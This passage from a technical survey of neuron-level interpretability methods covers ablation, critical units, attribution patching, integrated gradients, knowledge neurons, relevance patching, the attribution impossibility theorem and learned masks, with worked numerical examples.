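The researchers tested the 64 subsets with nearly all other MLP neurons in those six layers set to zero. In the intact model, other neurons might compensate for some losses or make others worse. The researchers also drew the 100 prompts from those on which the group had already passed tests of necessity and sufficiency, so the results cannot show how often the model relies on these neurons after "an". The test on 8,000 prompts is better evidence for that, because the researchers chose those prompts without checking whether the group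 was active. In that test, however, removing the group had little effect when a common expression already determined the next word, as in "to give you an example".

Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies information from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Removing neurons one at a time would have revealed this neuron but none of the six "an" neurons. A large effect from removing one neuron is therefore good evidence that the model depends on it, but a small effect may only mean that another neuron can compensate.

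### Neurons that the whole model depends on

A neuron can also pass an ablation test because the model can't do anything without it. In *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of units that a model can't function without. They added random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token text 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed. Then they set units to zero, starting from the top of the ranking, until the model's perplexity was at least ten times as high. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

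In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 units. The effect was largest in Google's Gemma-7B, where zeroing three units raised perplexity from about 10 to 6 × 10^21, and smallest in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where zeroing 45 units raised it from 7.4 to 101. Three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks after three to seven units were zeroed. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, answered a question about the capital of France with a row of backslashes.

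These units can be redundant too. Qin and colleagues tested removing every combination of the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which normally has a perplexity of 17.9. Removing one unit raised perplexity to at most 18.5, two to at most 19.7, and three to at most 24.9, but removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Any one of the four is enough to prevent this jump, just as either neuron is enough in the two-neuron model.

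Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, used a different search and called the neurons they found keystone neurons. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks, and selected neurons that were strongly active on all four. The sets ranged from 22 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. In the reported tests, zeroing them reduced accuracy to zero on a benchmark for each area. Removing the same number of random neurons usually did little harm, although in Qwen3-8B it lowered mathematics accuracy from 94% to 64%.

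An accuracy of zero can overstate the damage. Qwen3-8B scored zero on MMLU after losing its keystone neurons, but MMLU is a four-option test on which random guessing gives 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model stopped giving answers in a recognisable form. It could still predict ordinary text fairly well, as its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5.

The counts are also hard to compare with those for single behaviours, because both studies include units that are not neurons in the strict sense. Ji and colleagues count rows or columns of every projection matrix, including those in attention blocks, which gives 1,245,184 units in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the critical units in Qin and colleagues' study are in the down projection, so they appear to be coordinates of the MLP block's output. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one study reports 10 critical units and the other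 1,077. The number depends on the type of unit, how units are ranked and how collapse is defined.

Why these units matter so much is not settled. Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of the critical units by different factors and measured perplexity:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
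| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

The results suggest that the later layers depend on the activations being large in magnitude. Halving the activations did little damage, and reversing their signs did far less damage than zeroing them. If the model mainly relied on the information in these activations, reversing every value should be at least as harmful as deleting it. The collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision, so rounding errors are unlikely to have caused it.

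Ji and colleagues got a different result when they replaced the keystone activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their average over a response, or with their value at the first generated token. Accuracy still fell to zero, and they concluded that the model needs the exact value at each token. The collapse with averages is surprising because they also found that keystone neurons vary relatively little from token to token. The two studies' scaling results also differ, since Ji and colleagues reported steep losses from fairly small changes in two Qwen2.5 models. The two groups may have found different kinds of units.

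Both studies found that the critical units are largely the same whatever the input. Qin and colleagues reported identical sets for 16 texts in five languages. Ji and colleagues repeated their search with five separate groups of prompts, and the resulting sets overlapped by 74% to 97% on average, depending on the model. Units like these would pass an ablation test for almost any behaviour, including subject-verb agreement, without being specific to it.

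Researchers can guard against this by also measuring the damage on unrelated text. Counterfactual replacement also helps, because it leaves a unit unchanged if its activation is the same on both prompts. Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 neurons that ranked among the most important in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. They kept these neurons active when testing whether a group was sufficient, so that the test would not fail just because the model had lost something it needs for all text.

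### Different concepts at different activation levels

Some neurons take part in several behaviours, but not all. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, investigated whether such a neuron handles different concepts at different levels of activation. Their "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, so they belong to the residual stream. Their "concepts" are the labels of standard datasets, such as business, sports, world news and science for news articles. For each concept, a coordinate's activations roughly followed a bell curve. In the highest-ranked coordinates, the curves for different concepts had different centres and often overlapped only in part.

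The researchers used these curves to remove a concept more selectively. If a coordinate has an average activation of μ and a standard deviation of σ on business articles, they set it to zero only when its activation falls between

μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ

and leave it unchanged otherwise. This range contains almost 99% of the activations on business articles if they follow a normal distribution. The comparison method zeroes the same coordinates on every input. Both methods change 30% of the coordinates in the second-to-last layer of Llama-3.2-3B, and 50% in BERT and GPT-2, so this is a much broader intervention than removing a handful of neurons.

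On news articles, Llama's accuracy on the target topic fell by about 93 percentage points with both full and range-based zeroing. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points with full zeroing and 48 with range-based zeroing. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 12.8 with full zeroing and to 8.0 with range-based zeroing. In GPT-2, full zeroing lowered accuracy on the other topics by 16 points and range-based zeroing by 6, but range-based zeroing reduced the model's confidence on those topics more.

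Part of the improvement is built into the method, because it changes fewer activations whenever a value falls outside the range. The width of the range helps explain why the remaining damage is still large. Suppose a coordinate's activations on business and sports articles follow equally wide bell curves. If the centres are one standard deviation apart, the range for business also covers 93% of the activations on sports articles. That share is still 31% at three standard deviations, and it falls below 1% only at about five.

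Activation ranges also affect the choice of replacement value. In the first section's example, a neuron had an activation of 4 on plural subjects and 1 on singular ones. Replacing 4 with 1 turns a plural signal into a singular one, whereas replacing it with 0 gives a value typical of neither. Counterfactual replacement is therefore the more direct test of whether the neuron controls the choice between "are" and "is".

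## Evidence from gradients: estimating every neuron's effect at once

Gradients let us estimate the effect of patching every neuron without running the model separately for each one. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the output measure m changes when the neuron's activation rises slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds this rate for every neuron in one backward pass through the model. Multiplying a neuron's gradient by the intended change in its activation estimates the effect of patching it. The estimate extrapolates from a tiny change to a large one, and gradient methods differ mainly in how they handle the resulting errors.

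### Attribution patching

Consider m as a function of one neuron's activation, with everything else about the prompt fixed. Let h be the activation on the original prompt and h′ the replacement value. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the function by its tangent at h:

m(h′) ≈ m(h) + (h′ − h) × ∂m/∂h

Patching lowers the output by m(h) − m(h′), so the estimated loss is

score = (h − h′) × ∂m/∂h

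A neuron that supports the behaviour gets a positive score. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which reverses every sign. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) credits the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda with introducing this estimate, called attribution patching, in 2022. Attribution patching takes two forward passes, which record the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass. For a two-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, these three passes replace 917,504 patched runs.

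A small example shows when the estimate is accurate. Suppose a neuron contributes a vector of length h to the residual stream, at right angles to everything else there, and the rest has a squared length of 48. The model then divides by the total length, so that

m = 6h / √(h² + 48)

At h = 4, the total length is 8, m is 3, and the gradient is 288 / 8³ = 0.5625. If the counterfactual prompt changes the activation to 3.8, the score is 0.2 × 0.5625 = 0.113, and real patching lowers m by 0.115. With a replacement value of 3, the score is 0.56 and the real drop is 0.62. With zero ablation, the score is 2.25 and the real drop is 3, so the score underestimates the effect by a quarter.

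Attribution patching gives both neurons a score of 0 in the two-neuron model from the first section, m = min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1. The sum is 2, well above the ceiling of 1, so a slight change in either activation has no effect on the output, and both gradients are zero. Removing one neuron at a time also gives each a score of 0. Attribution patching therefore fails to detect redundancy just as single ablations do, and it adds approximation errors of its own.

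### How far effects stay linear

The size of those errors depends on how straight the curves are in real models. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024) measured their straightness in seven models with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used factual questions that the model answers correctly in one word, such as the name of Japan's capital. For each question, they picked neurons at random, shifted one activation up and down in small steps, and recorded the probability of the right answer. They counted a neuron as linear if the correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95 in absolute value for shifts of up to 2.

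By this standard, 92% to 97% of neurons were linear in six of the models, including 95% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 65% were linear in Qwen2.5-7B.

These figures probably overstate how well gradients work for the neurons that matter most. A linear approximation works best for small disturbances, and a random neuron barely disturbs the later layers, whereas neurons at the top of an attribution ranking have larger effects. Zhao and colleagues likewise attribute the stronger linearity of larger models to the smaller influence of each neuron. The threshold of 0.95 is also lenient. The neuron in the normalisation example would count as linear, since its correlation is above 0.99 for shifts of up to 2, but its gradient underestimates by a quarter the effect of zeroing it.

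Testing a circuit means changing thousands of neurons together, so it also matters whether their effects add up. Zhao and colleagues shifted groups of up to 4,096 random neurons by at most 0.5 each, in BERT-base and Llama 2 7B. The correlation between predicted and actual changes fell as the groups grew, but remained at least 0.7 for the largest. Larger shifts made the predictions less accurate.

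The gradients from backpropagation closely matched the measured slopes in size, with an average correlation of 0.96 between absolute values. Puzzlingly, the average correlation was −0.43 when signs were included. Multiplying each gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation removed most of the mismatch, raising the correlation to 0.9998 in BERT-base and 0.73 in Llama-3.1-8B. The slope of a smooth function approaches its gradient, sign included, as the range shrinks, so a discrepancy that depends on the activation's sign more likely comes from how the experiment defined its shifts or gradients than from the models.

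### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients (IG), which averages the gradient along a path instead of using its value at a single point. The path is a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a vector of zeros, to the real values x. The score of coordinate j is

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫ ∂m/∂x_j dα, with α running from 0 to 1

where the gradient is taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Computers replace the integral with a sum over n steps:

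IG_j ≈ (x_j − x′_j) × (1/n) × Σ ∂m/∂x_j at x′ + (i/n)(x − x′), for i = 1, …, n

Each IG step needs its own forward and backward pass. On Llama 2 7B, Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 19.3 seconds for IG and 0.15 seconds for a plain gradient.

The exact scores of all coordinates add up to m(x) − m(x′), the total change in output between the baseline and real values. This property is called completeness, and it is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit.

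When both activations in the two-neuron model rise together from 0 to 1, their sum, 2α, stays below the ceiling for the first half of the path. Each gradient is 1 in that half and 0 in the second. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5, so each neuron scores 0.5 and the total is 1, as completeness requires. These scores are also the neurons' Shapley values. A ten-step sum is slightly less reliable because its fifth step lands exactly on the corner of the curve, where the gradient has no unique value. The first four steps have a gradient of 1, so the score is 0.4 or 0.5, depending on which value the software uses at the corner.

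If a instead rises from 0 to 1 while b stays at 1, the sum is never below the ceiling, so a scores 0, and by symmetry so does b. When only one neuron moves, integrating the derivative gives the difference between the function's values at the two ends of the path, which is exactly the effect of ablating that neuron. The score's meaning therefore depends on the path, since a joint path divides the credit between redundant neurons.

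Integrated gradients (IG) was designed to score a network's inputs, and Arora and colleagues distinguish three ways researchers have adapted it to internal neurons. Conductance moves the model's input from a baseline to its real value in steps, and for each neuron it sums the gradient times the change in activation at each step. IG-inputs also moves the input, but it averages the gradients and then multiplies by the total change in activation. IG-activations moves the neurons' activations directly.

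These versions can disagree even on simple cases. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where its gradient is 1, and stays at 1 in the second half, where its gradient is 0. Conductance gives the neuron a score of 1, but IG-inputs gives it 0.5 because it also counts the second half of the path, where the neuron no longer changes. Two studies that both report using IG may therefore have computed different scores.

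### Knowledge neurons

The first well-known use of IG on individual neurons in a language model was a search for stored facts. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) studied a version of BERT with 12 layers and 3,072 neurons in each MLP block, or 36,864 in all. The model was given sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and the output measure was the probability of the right answer. The data covered 27,738 facts about 34 relations, with an average of between eight and nine phrasings per relation. The search had four steps.

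1. For each phrasing, compute the IG score of every neuron at the position of the blank, with 20 steps from an activation of 0 to the real one.
2. Keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
3. Of these, keep the neurons that recur in more than 70% of the phrasings of the same fact. This is meant to discard neurons that respond to a particular wording.
4. Raise or lower the 70% threshold, five percentage points at a time, until the average number of neurons per fact is between 2 and 5.

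The search found 4.13 neurons per fact on average. Its last step guarantees a number of about this size, so the result is not evidence that BERT stores a fact in four neurons. The small overlap between the sets is more informative. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts about different relations shared 0.09. When Dai and colleagues scored neurons by activation size instead, these averages were 2.85 and 1.92.

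Interventions confirmed that the selected neurons affect the answers. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. For neurons chosen by activation size, both interventions changed the probability by less than 2%. The selected neurons also responded to new text from the web, with an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer masked. Their average was 0.019 on sentences found by searching for the first part alone. The neurons are therefore unlikely to be responding only to quirks of the templates.

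Dai and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from each selected neuron's output vector and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34% of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons. Random neurons are a weak control, because editing a neuron's output vector has almost no effect if the neuron is nearly inactive on the prompt. Neurons with activations similar to those of the selected neurons would have been a stricter control.

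The path they used is also uncertain. Their formula moves one neuron at a time, which would require about 6.6 million gradients for a fact with nine phrasings, but the search took only 13.3 seconds per fact on average. The program presumably moved many neurons together, such as a whole layer. If so, redundant neurons would have shared the credit, as they do on a joint path.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar, using 1,000 sentence pairs in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses". The search identified the same neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and a second neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of plural words that were not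 used in the search, such as "both" and "several".

The neuron seems to promote words that often occur with plural nouns, rather than track grammatical number itself. Zeroing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is more common before plural nouns but can precede a singular one ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of which words tend to occur together, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge of grammar or facts.

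They also found that zeroing the neurons reversed BERT's choice between the right and the wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. This is compatible with the results of Dai and colleagues, since an answer whose probability falls by 29%, say from 0.60 to 0.43, can easily remain the top prediction. They also cite other researchers' tests, in which knowledge-neuron edits to facts succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

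The critique is strong against the idea that a few neurons store a fact. It is weaker on what the neurons for facts respond to, because its evidence about word patterns comes from grammar, mainly from one neuron and a handful of words. The effect on final choices could also be small because other neurons make up for the missing ones. In either case, the neurons that IG selected influence the answer but don't determine it.

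### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

IG reduces the errors of a single gradient by computing more gradients. In *AtP\**, Kramár and colleagues instead looked for the causes of the errors. They were most concerned about false negatives, components that matter but have an attribution patching score close to zero, and found two causes.

Saturated attention is one case where the gradient estimate fails. An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector for each position, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two positions and the first one's score is higher by 10. Its weight is 0.99995, and the gradient of that weight with respect to the score difference is only 0.000045. If patching lowers the difference by 20, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.0009. The weight actually falls almost to zero, and the head takes nearly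 all its information from the other position.

The remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly with the patched queries or keys and use gradients only for the steps after it. This takes little extra compute, because the softmax is a small part of the model's computation. However, it corrects only the scores of the queries and keys themselves. A neuron in an earlier layer that influences a query is still scored using the ordinary gradient through the softmax.

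The other cause is cancellation between paths, which affects neurons directly. A neuron can raise the output through one path and lower it through another. Suppose its direct effect is +2 and its effect through a later layer is −1, but the gradient estimate of the second effect is −1.95. The estimated total is then 0.05, while the true total is 1.

AtP\* finds such neurons by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradients that pass through that layer, and then averaging the absolute values of the scores. Blocking the later layer in this example leaves the direct effect of 2, so the average rises. Llama-3.1-8B requires 32 backward passes. Because the average uses absolute values, the final score no longer indicates whether the neuron supports or opposes the behaviour.

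Even with both corrections, Kramár and colleagues use the scores to decide what to patch first. They advise running real activation patching on the top candidates in order of score, and they add a statistical test that bounds the chance of having missed an important component. Checking the candidates one by one removes false positives, but it would not add redundant neurons to the list, such as a and b in the two-neuron model.

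### Relevance patching

RelP (relevance patching) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that researchers first used to explain image classifiers. It changes only the backward pass, so the model's output stays the same. During the backward pass, RelP treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants, fixed at the values they had on the prompt. For Llama's architecture, Arora and colleagues use the following rules.

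| Operation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divide x by a measure of its overall size | Treat the size as a constant |
| SiLU | z × σ(z) | Treat σ(z) as a constant |
| Attention | Add up vectors from other positions, multiplied by attention weights | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Product in the gated MLP | SiLU(g) × u | Halve the gradient for both factors |

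In the normalisation example, m = 6h / √(h² + 48), the denominator is 8 at h = 4. The first rule treats the denominator as a constant, which gives a slope of 6/8 = 0.75 instead of 0.5625.

| Replacement value | Real loss | Estimate from the plain gradient | Estimate with the denominator frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 0.115 | 0.113 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.616 | 0.563 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 2.143 | 1.688 | 2.250 |
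| 0 | 3.000 | 2.250 | 3.000 |

Freezing the denominator gives the exact effect of zero ablation and a good estimate for a replacement value of 1. For small changes it is less accurate than the plain gradient, which is the true slope at h = 4. RelP is therefore a different approximation from the gradient, better suited to large changes such as ablations.

The same idea helps with saturation. Transformers contain no operation like min(1, a + b), but we can treat it the way RelP treats SiLU. The ceiling turns a sum of 2 into an output of 1, so on this prompt it multiplies its input by 0.5. If we hold that factor constant, each neuron has a slope of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. This matches IG on a joint path and needs only one backward pass.

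The rule for products prevents double counting. For example, suppose a gated unit computes SiLU(p) × q, where p = 2 and q = 3 come from two different neurons in an earlier layer. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the output is 2 × 0.88 × 3 = 5.28. With σ(2) frozen, the slope for p is 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, so p's score against a baseline of zero is 2 × 2.64 = 5.28. The slope for q is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, so its score is 3 × 1.76 = 5.28. Together the two scores are twice the output. Halving both gradients gives each neuron a score of 2.64, so the scores add up to the output of 5.28.

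Arora and colleagues prove the general case. With σ frozen, doubling all the inputs of a gated MLP block multiplies its output by four. For any function with this property, the sum of each input times its gradient is twice the output. Without the rule, a path's score would double at each gated MLP block, making it 1,024 times too large after ten blocks. The other frozen operations are linear, so they preserve the total without correction.

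Conservation has been proved only for scores that multiply the full activation by its coefficient, which amounts to a baseline of zero. With a counterfactual prompt, RelP multiplies the coefficient by h − h′ instead, and the scores may not add up to the difference in output between the two prompts. Even when the total is conserved, a neuron's score may not accurately predict the effect of ablating that neuron alone. In the gated unit, zeroing either neuron removes the whole output of 5.28, but each neuron's score is half of that because the method divides the credit between two neurons that are both necessary, as the Shapley value would.

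Some neurons affect the output by changing which positions a later head attends to. RelP also misses this effect, because its attention rule freezes the attention weights. AtP\*, by contrast, is designed to measure changes in attention more accurately.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with real activation patching in eight models. Their 100 prompt pairs followed templates such as "After Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which the model should continue with "Anna". The counterfactual prompt swapped the two names. RelP matched real patching more closely than attribution patching did on MLP outputs and the residual stream, with smaller gains on attention outputs. The largest contrast they highlight was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

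The correlation of 0.006 does not show that attribution patching fails for neurons, because the test scored the entire output of an MLP block at each position, and replacing that output is a much larger change than replacing one activation. A few extreme errors can also sharply lower this type of correlation. Nanda had already found that attribution patching is unreliable for the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small, which acts as an extension of the token embedding. Arora and colleagues tested individual neurons on subject-verb agreement. RelP found smaller circuits than IG-activations and used one backward pass instead of ten.

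RelP also requires more judgement than a plain gradient, because someone has to choose a rule for each type of operation, and a new architecture may need new rules.

### The impossibility theorem

Completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the total change in output, guarantees less than it seems to. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether complete scores can show how the output responds to a moderate change in one feature, such as whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output. The features in the paper are a model's inputs, but the argument also applies to neurons if we treat their activations as inputs to the rest of the model.

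The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Suppose someone wants to use a feature's score to decide between two hypotheses about how the output behaves near the feature's current value. Let sensitivity be the probability of correctly detecting the second behaviour, and specificity the probability of correctly recognising the first, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that, for any complete and linear method and any decision rule based only on its scores,

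specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, which reaches this limit, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest and that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

A complete attribution score depends on the whole distance between a neuron's baseline and its activation, so it can hide how the output changes close to the activation. For example, suppose a single neuron has an activation h of 1 and a baseline of 0. In one model, the output equals h. In another, it rises as 3h until h = 0.5, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls as 2 − h. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real activation, so every complete method gives the neuron a score of 1 in both models.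 But raising the activation to 1.1 increases the output to 1.1 in the first model and lowers it to 0.9 in the second.

For neuron attribution, this matters most when people want to strengthen a neuron. A positive IG score does not guarantee that raising the neuron's activation will promote the behaviour, and a zero score does not mean that the output is insensitive to the neuron.

The theorem does not rule out using scores to predict ablations. Ablation moves the activation to the baseline, and in the one-neuron example the score of 1 exactly equals the loss that ablation causes in both models. With many neurons, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so predictions about individual neurons or small groups can still be wrong, but the theorem does not address those errors. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that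 the gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the change is small enough. In the one-neuron example, the gradient is 1 in the first model and −1 in the second.

The result also concerns the worst case. Attribution might work better on the models people train in practice, and most methods give correct answers for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and checked whether the scores predicted the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images all the methods were comparable to guessing. These networks were not language models and the features were inputs, so it is still unclear how large the problem is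 for neurons.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. For neurons, that means intervening on them. Optimising the scores for the task itself also follows this advice and takes less compute. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) do this in *Matryoshka Attribution* by training a mask over the model's components. They argue that the theorem does not apply to their method, which produces only a ranking. The ranking stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, so the scores have no fixed total. More importantly, training adjusts the ranking to preserve the behaviour when the lower-ranked components are ablated, which is the property a circuit needs.

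## Evidence from learned masks: training a selection of neurons

With gradient methods, researchers first score the neurons and then check whether the top-scoring ones preserve the behaviour. Mask learning turns that check into the training objective. The model's weights stay frozen, every neuron gets a mask value between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts these values until the model performs the task with few neurons. Training partly ablates many neurons at once, so it can account for interactions that ablating one neuron at a time misses.

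### The loss and the problem of counting

As in the first section, the masked model runs with z_j h_j + (1 − z_j) c_j in place of each activation h_j, where c_j is the ablation value. Training minimises

loss = task loss(z) + λ × (number of neurons with z_j > 0)

The task loss, such as the negative logit difference or the KL divergence from the intact model, is low when the masked model preserves the behaviour. The constant λ is the penalty for each neuron kept. At λ = 0.01, keeping a neuron reduces the total loss only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.01.

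The task loss is easy to differentiate. Its derivative with respect to z_j is (h_j − c_j) times the gradient at the neuron, which is the attribution patching formula applied to a partly ablated model. The count of mask values above zero is harder to minimize. Lowering z_j from 0.7 to 0.6 doesn't change the count, so its derivative there is 0, and at z_j = 0 the count jumps by 1 and has no derivative. The count therefore gives gradient descent no information about which neurons to drop, and trying all 2^n on-off masks is impossible.

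The simplest remedy is the L1 penalty, which researchers also use for probes. For masks, it replaces the count with the sum of the mask values, which has the same slope everywhere, but it also lowers the mask values of useful neurons. Suppose a single neuron has mask value z, the task loss is (1 − z)², and λ = 0.5. Under the count penalty, keeping the neuron at z = 1 gives a total loss of 0.5 and dropping it gives 1, so the best mask value is exactly 1. Under the L1 penalty, the total loss is (1 − z)² + 0.5z, which is lowest at z = 0.75. Researchers then have to round such values to get a list of neurons, and the rounded mask is no longer the one that training optimised.

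### Three ways to get masks of 0 and 1

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, avoided this shrinkage by making the mask random. They wanted to prune networks while training them, and interpretability researchers later applied the method to frozen models. Each neuron has a trainable number, log α. At every training step the method draws a random u between 0 and 1 for each neuron and computes

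s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The first line produces a random number between 0 and 1 that tends to be close to 1 when log α is large. The second line stretches the range to between −0.1 and 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The result follows what Louizos and colleagues call the hard concrete distribution. With β = 0.5 and log α = 0, a draw of u = 0.2 gives s = 0.06, which is stretched to −0.03 and then set to a mask value of exactly 0. A draw of 0.7 gives a mask value of 0.91, and a draw of 0.8 gives exactly 1.

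The probability that a neuron's mask value is above zero is

P(z_j > 0) = σ(log α_j − β log(0.1 / 1.1))

or 0.77 in this example. Unlike the count, this probability changes smoothly with log α. The sum over all neurons is the expected number of neurons kept, and training can use it as the penalty. After training, the randomness disappears, and each neuron gets the stretched and cut-off value of σ(log α). The method has a cost, because a draw that lands on exactly 0 or 1 passes no gradient from the task loss back to log α. In the example, that happens in almost half of the draws.

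A second approach gradually sharpens an ordinary sigmoid. The mask value is z_j = σ(s_j / τ), where s_j is a trainable score and τ is a temperature. Arora and colleagues tested a version of this as a baseline for *Matryoshka Attribution*, lowering τ from 50 to 0.1 during training. A neuron with a score of 1 has a mask value of 0.505 at first, 0.73 when τ reaches 1, and 0.99995 at the end. All neurons start about half on, so gradients reach all of them, and the final mask is almost binary. Late in training, however, the curve is nearly flat at clearly positive or negative scores, so early mistakes are hard to correct.

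The third approach, the straight-through estimator, rounds each mask value to 0 or 1 in the forward pass and ignores the rounding in the backward pass. The model therefore always runs with each neuron either fully kept or fully removed. But the gradient is computed for a different function than the one the model ran, so it is biased, as Louizos and colleagues point out.

### Early results and a hard limit

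In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) applied hard concrete masks to an LSTM language model with 1,300 hidden units to find units that could flip a prediction, for instance from a singular verb to a plural one. Training adjusted both the mask and the replacement values, and a KL penalty discouraged changes to the model's other predictions. Replacing the values of five units at the subject of the sentence flipped the verb in 88.8% of cases. In sentences such as "The economist [verb] because he", replacing an average of 5.7 units flipped the pronoun in 95.8% of cases.

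The searches only partly agreed on which units to replace. In ten runs on verbs, four units appeared every time, one appeared in 60% of runs and another in 30%. On pronouns, three units appeared in every run and seven others in 10% to 60%. Many of the learned replacement values for pronouns were −1 or 1, the limits of what an LSTM unit can output. These units can evidently control the prediction, but such extreme values may exaggerate how much they normally affect it.

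In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) set a hard limit on the number of neurons, whereas a penalty controls that number only indirectly, through λ. Their "neurons" are coordinates of attention head outputs, and the goal is to make a model perform a task, such as translating English words into French, without examples in the prompt. For each coordinate, they computed the average difference in activation between prompts with ten examples and prompts with none. They estimated the coordinates' effects using gradients modified much like those in RelP, and chose the coordinates with the largest estimates. An optimiser refined the selection and the size of each change for up to 50 steps while staying within the limit, and they repeated the search from several starting points.

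Across three models and 12 tasks, changing 1 to 64 coordinates, fewer than 0.1% of those available, was typically enough to activate the task. The refinement matters because some of the 16 coordinates with the highest estimated effects on translation lowered the score of the right answer. The best strength for one coordinate also depended on the strength of another in a different layer. Because the method adds something to the model's activations, these results show how few coordinates can switch a task on, but normal processing of the task may involve many more.

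### One fact, several tasks

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, used masks to ask whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each way of asking about it. They tested facts such as the capital of France in several formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. The facts came from five relations, and the main models were OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B. They included only facts that a model knew well in every format.

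For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask over all attention heads and MLP neurons. Here the mask marks the components to remove. Training uses the straight-through estimator and a loss that combines five requirements.

1. Necessity: setting the selected components to zero should lower the probability of the right answer to chance, which is 0 for open questions and 0.25 for four-option questions. For formats with fixed options, a further term raises the probability of the wrong options, so that the model changes its answer instead of failing to give one.
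2. Sufficiency: the researchers replace "France" with a meaningless placeholder such as "xx" and insert the selected components' activations from the original prompt. The probability of "Paris" should return to its original level.
3. Specificity of removal: setting the components to zero should not affect other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.
4. Specificity of restoration: inserting the components' activations into prompts with a placeholder should not restore those other facts or formats.
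5. Sparsity: the mask should select few components.

The fourth requirement excludes components that help with almost any question. Without it, a mask could pass the sufficiency test by including neurons that restore the general ability to name capitals.

The sparsity penalty has separate terms for heads and neurons:

sparsity loss = (share of heads selected) + (share of MLP neurons selected)

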